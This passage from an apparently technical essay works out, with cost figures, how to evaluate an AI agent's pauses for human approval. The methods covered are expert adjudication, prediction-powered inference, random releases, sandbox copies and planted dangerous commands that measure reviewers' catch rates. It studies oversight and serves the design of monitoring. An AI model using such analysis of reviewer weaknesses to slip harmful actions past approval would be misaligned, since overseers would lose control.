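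Careful adjudication is expensive. The cardiac panel spent 1,032 expert-hours on 4,381 estimates, or about 14 minutes per estimate and 43 minutes per patient. At $100 an hour, spending 43 minutes of expert time on each agent action would cost about $72 per action. Adjudicating all 1,000 paused actions would cost $72,000, although running them all would cause only $20,000 of damage. Adjudicating a random sample of 200 would cost about $14,400, while releasing 200 would cause $4,000 of expected damage. If three experts spent five minutes each on every sampled action, the cost would fall to $5,000, but they would have less time to find out whether anyone still needed the branch.

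## Combining the methods for one agent

Experts can judge every paused action, but they may be wrong. Releasing some paused actions at random shows what happens when they go ahead, but only for those few. An evaluator can use the released actions to measure how far off the experts are, then adjust the experts' estimate for all the paused actions by that amount.

### Correcting many judgments with a few outcomes

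Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. For an average, it works out as

corrected estimate = average judgment over all cases − average error on the cases with known outcomes,

where the error is the judgment minus the outcome. Suppose experts put the average risk of the 1,000 paused actions in version B at 6.0 percent. The company releases a random 100 of them. The experts had put the average risk of those 100 at 6.5 percent, and 4 did harm, so the experts were 2.5 points too high. The corrected estimate is 6.0 − 2.5, or 3.5 percent, which means 35 harmful actions. The true number is 40.

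The released actions alone would have given an estimate of 4 percent. The corrected estimate is lower because the experts thought the released actions were slightly riskier than the rest, which suggests an unlucky sample. Here the correction moves the estimate away from the true value, as sometimes happens with a single sample.

The method is a simple case of the doubly robust estimator, as Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) show in *PPI++*. Here the experts' predictions replace the outcome model. Their predictions for all the paused actions add up to 60 harmful actions. For the released actions, they predicted 6.5 harmful actions and 4 occurred, an overestimate of 2.5. Each paused action had a 10 percent chance of release, so the evaluator multiplies this error by ten and subtracts 25 from 60, which again gives 35. If the chance of release varies, the evaluator has to divide each action's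 error by that action's chance of release.

The experts' figures should not count as outcomes. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of adding expert guesses about untaken actions to a doubly robust estimate. The estimate stayed unbiased when biased guesses were used only to build the outcome model, but their bias carried through when they also replaced missing results. In the example, an evaluator would make this mistake by adding the experts' figures for the 900 unreleased actions to the 4 known harms, which gives 57.5 harmful actions.

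The released actions must also be a random sample of everything the estimate covers. Suppose the experts overstate every risk by half, and the company releases only actions from the 0.6 percent band. The experts estimate 0.9 percent for that band, which is 0.3 points too high. Subtracting 0.3 points from their 6 percent average for all 1,000 pauses gives 5.7 percent. The true figure is 4 percent, and the company could not detect the mistake from its data.

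Finally, the experts must judge the released actions before anyone knows the outcomes. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the same outcomes to train a model and to correct it makes the model's errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow.

### When the correction narrows the interval

With n known outcomes and N other cases, the 95 percent interval around the corrected estimate is roughly

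± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ n + variance of the judgments ÷ N).

Without the judgments, the 95% margin of error is ± 1.96 × √(variance of the outcomes ÷ n). So when N is much larger than n, the correction reduces the margin if the judgments' errors vary less than the outcomes do. Song and colleagues express the same condition as the variance of the judgments being less than twice their covariance with the outcomes.

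For rare harms, even excellent experts barely pass this test. If they rank the example's three risk bands perfectly but overstate every risk by half, the correction narrows the interval by less than 2 percent, because most of the noise comes from chance. If they still rank the bands perfectly but estimate every risk at three times its true value, the correction widens the interval by about 13 percent. With one action in ten released, the correction helps only if their estimates are less than 1.8 times the true risks.

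*PPI++* fixes this fault by giving the judgments an adjustable weight, which the evaluator estimates from the data. A weight of zero leaves the judgments out. With the best weight, the interval in the example is about 3 percent narrower, so 94 releases give the precision that would otherwise require 100. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such studies, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the predictions carry no information. Estimating the weight also takes data. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that the adjustable version helps only if the correlation between judgments and outcomes exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2). The correlation in the example is 0.26, so the evaluator would need at least 17 releases. Harm is not normally distributed, but the result suggests that an evaluator with ten releases should ignore the experts'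 judgments.

Copies of the environment can do much better, because they predict the outcome, not just its probability. If copies reproduce 80 percent of the harms and raise no false alarms, they are wrong about only 8 of the 1,000 actions, and the interval shrinks to a little over half its width. But 100 random releases will include none of those eight more than 40 percent of the time. When that happens, the copies will seem perfect and the interval will be too narrow.

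Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found this problem in card fraud data. Only 223 of the 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, and the model gave 39 of those a fraud probability below 1 percent. They tested methods that let a model choose which transactions to check. When the methods checked 2.5 percent of the transactions, their 95 percent intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for random sampling, whether or not the estimate used the model's predictions. A model seldom selects a fraudulent transaction for checking when it is confident the transaction is legitimate, so the evaluator misses the fraud and underestimates the uncertainty.

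Judgments can also guide the sampling, which is safer. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted AI outputs into ten bands by an automatic score and looked up existing human labels for a random sample from each band, in proportion to its size. After that, the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1 to 5 percent. In the worked example, drawing 20, 30 and 50 releases from the three bands would provide all the benefit that perfect experts could add.

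Across 19 question-answering systems, taking more labels from the bands that looked uncertain reduced the error by up to 50 percent in some cases and increased it by up to 72 percent in others. In the worst case, the rule cut the top band from 25 labels to 5 because its scores were close to 1, although the cited evidence did not support 23 percent of the answers in that band.

### Cheap scores and expensive labels

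Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a budget between a cheap rating and an expensive one. If every case gets the cheap rating, the best share to send for the expensive one is

√[(cheap cost ÷ expensive cost) × E ÷ (V − E)],

where E is the mean squared error of the cheap rating and V is the variance of the expensive one. If E is close to V or above it, the cheap rating is not worth buying.

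Suppose a run in a copy costs $0.50, a release costs $20 in expected damage, and the copies are as good as before. The company should then run every paused action in a copy and release about 8 percent of them. This would give the same accuracy as releases alone at about 64 percent lower cost. Three experts spending five minutes each cost $25 per action, which is more than a release, so they can't serve as the cheap source. A company that looked only at its own costs would rather release an action than ask experts about it, so the argument for using experts has to rest on the risk that releases pose to other people.

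*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes SCALE, a method that adjusts the division between human and AI checks as evidence comes in. For each item, it chooses whether to use an AI judge, a person, or the AI first and then perhaps a person, and it stops checking when the evidence is strong enough. In simulations, SCALE was used to tell whether 10 or 20 percent of items had a certain property, with an AI judge that was right 80 percent of the time. When a human check cost ten times as much as an AI check, SCALE cost 36 percent less than the cheaper of using only people or only the AI. Stricter error limits raised the saving to 39 percent. When a human check cost twice as much, or 50 times as much, SCALE saved almost nothing.

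SCALE assumes that a human check reveals the truth. That is reasonable for audits of actions that ran, but not for paused actions, whose outcomes are hidden.

### A month's evaluation for $6,000

The company in version B could sort its 1,000 paused actions by what it can safely do with them. Suppose 600 are self-contained, such as file edits, and a copy can show most of their effects. Another 150 are small refunds from the 0.6 percent band that meet the conditions for release. The last 250 are messages to strangers, changes to access rights and other actions the company has barred from release. About 22 actions in the first group, 1 in the second and 17 in the third would do harm, though the evaluator doesn't know this.

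| Part of the evaluation | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review holdout on actions that ran | 100 suspected deletions, 300 others | $2,000 |
| Planted dangerous commands | 100 | $500 |
| Copies of self-contained actions | 600 | $300 |
| Random releases of small refunds | 100 of 150 | $300 expected damage |
| Expert panel | 60 barred actions, 40 with known outcomes | $2,500 |
| Reserve, since one bad refund can cost $500 | | $400 |

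These prices leave out the engineering work of building the copies. The 40 actions with known outcomes test whether the experts can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The experts should judge one action at a time. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) warns that clinicians may find it impossible to predict the result of a whole sequence of decisions that nobody made, and experts would probably have the same problem predicting an agent's later steps.

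The review holdout shows which runs the agent should have paused. If it confirms the suspicion about deletions of recently changed branches, pausing for approval before those deletions would save enough in the first month to cover the cost of the whole evaluation if the reviewer were perfect, but only $438 if the reviewer caught 12.5 percent of harmful actions.

The evaluator combines the results from the copies, the releases and the experts to estimate how many harms the pauses prevented. The copies should show 17 or 18 harms, which the evaluator divides by 0.8 to get about 22. If a hundred released refunds caused no harm, that would show only that the risk of harm from a refund is below about 3 percent, and the company would have to keep releasing refunds for three months to lower that limit to 1 percent. If the least worried expert's figures imply 10 harmful actions among the barred ones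 and the most worried expert's imply 30, the total is between 33 and 53, provided the other two estimates are right.

That range may be enough for a decision. If the company keeps ending every paused action, the pauses are worthwhile when stopping a harmless action costs less than $17, but not when it costs more than $28. If the company has reviewers answer the pauses instead, the reviews pay for themselves when the catch rate is above 30 percent and lose money when it is below 19 percent, even before counting wrong refusals. The 100 planted commands measure the catch rate. If a reviewer refuses 13 of them, the true rate is between about 7 and 21 percent, and nearly all of that range is below 19 percent. In that case, arguing further about the experts' figures would waste money, because improving the reviews would matter far more.

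The evaluation doesn't measure the outcomes of the 250 barred actions. They make up a quarter of the pauses but include 17 of the 40 harmful actions, and the estimate for them rests on opinion. The evaluation also misses any harm that auditors don't recognize and any effect that spreads beyond the copies. The company should store each action's chance of release so that it can later use off-policy evaluation on the same records to test a new rule for refunds, though not one for the barred actions.

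### The methods compared

| Method | Question it answers | Key assumption | Likely bias | Who bears the risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy evaluation | How would another rule for pausing have done? | Every choice had a known chance of being made | Pauses look needless if paused actions never ran | Nobody new, unless the company keeps choices random | Storing full contexts and probabilities |
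| Comparing reviewers | What share of paused actions is harmful? | Random assignment, and a trend that holds down to zero refusals | Too low if all reviewers refuse the worst cases | Customers who get unequal answers | Reviewers who don't know the project |
| Comparing cases at a cut-off | Are the least risky pauses worth it? | Nothing else changes at the cut-off | Pausing looks better if cheats stay just below the cut-off | Nobody new | Large numbers of similar actions |
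| Worst-case bounds | How far could the hidden outcomes change the answer? | None, or a stated limit on the difference in risk | None, but often too wide to use | Nobody new | Little |
| Release holdout | How many paused actions would do harm? | Random draw, and harm that surfaces in time | Too low if harm surfaces late | Users and third parties | The damage |
| Review holdout | Which runs should the agent have paused? | Auditors recognize harm | Too low | Nobody new | Reviewers' time |
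| Planted commands | What share of harmful actions do reviewers refuse? | Planted commands are as hard to spot as real ones | Too high if they are more obvious | Nobody | Reviewers' time |
| Copies | What would self-contained actions have done? | The copy behaves like the original | Too low where effects leave the copy | People whose data the company copies | Engineering |
| Expert adjudication | What would barred actions have done? | Experts can estimate the risk | Either way | People whose records the experts read | Experts' time |

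### When each harm costs $5 million

Now suppose the agent manages a company's main systems, and its rare disasters cost $5 million each. A review still costs $5, so with a perfect reviewer, the break-even risk is one in a million.

Showing that the risk is below that level would take about 3 million releases without a single disaster. A company with 1,000 paused actions a month would need 250 years. Better statistics can't get around this, because Ham and colleagues proved that no way of mixing AI and human checks can use fewer items than a test in which every outcome is known. Such a test needs about 6 million actions to tell a risk of one in a million from a risk of one in 10 million, with a 5 percent chance of each kind of error. If the risk is one in a million, releasing those actions would cause about six disasters and cost $30 million, as much as reviewing them all. A developer with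 millions of users could collect the data quickly, but people would still suffer the disasters.

Prediction-powered inference makes the estimate worse here by replacing a reasonable guess with false certainty. Suppose the experts put the risk of every action at three in a million, and the company releases 100 actions without a disaster. The experts' average error on those actions is three in a million, so the corrected estimate is exactly zero, with an interval of no width.

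Running 3 million actions in copies would cost $1.5 million and show only that disasters are rare in the copies. A better use of copies is to set up a dangerous situation, such as a database whose backup has failed, and see what the agent's command does to it. This shows how bad the damage could be, but not how often the situation arises.

The company can still make a sensible decision without knowing the risk. If its experts see a 10 percent chance that the risk is as high as one in 10,000, running the action costs at least $50 on average. A $5 review is worthwhile if the reviewer would catch at least a tenth of the disasters. The company can use planted commands to test whether the reviewer would. But this reasoning could justify pausing before almost anything, because somebody can always imagine a disaster. The company should therefore count the experts' 10 percent only if they can describe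 a specific way the action could cause the loss.

The company can also reduce the loss from each harm. If a tested backup limits the damage to $50,000, the break-even risk rises to one in 10,000, and 30,000 releases without harm would be enough. Those releases would still take two and a half years and, if the risk were exactly break-even, cause an expected $150,000 of damage. If each harm cost $500, 300 releases without harm would be enough.
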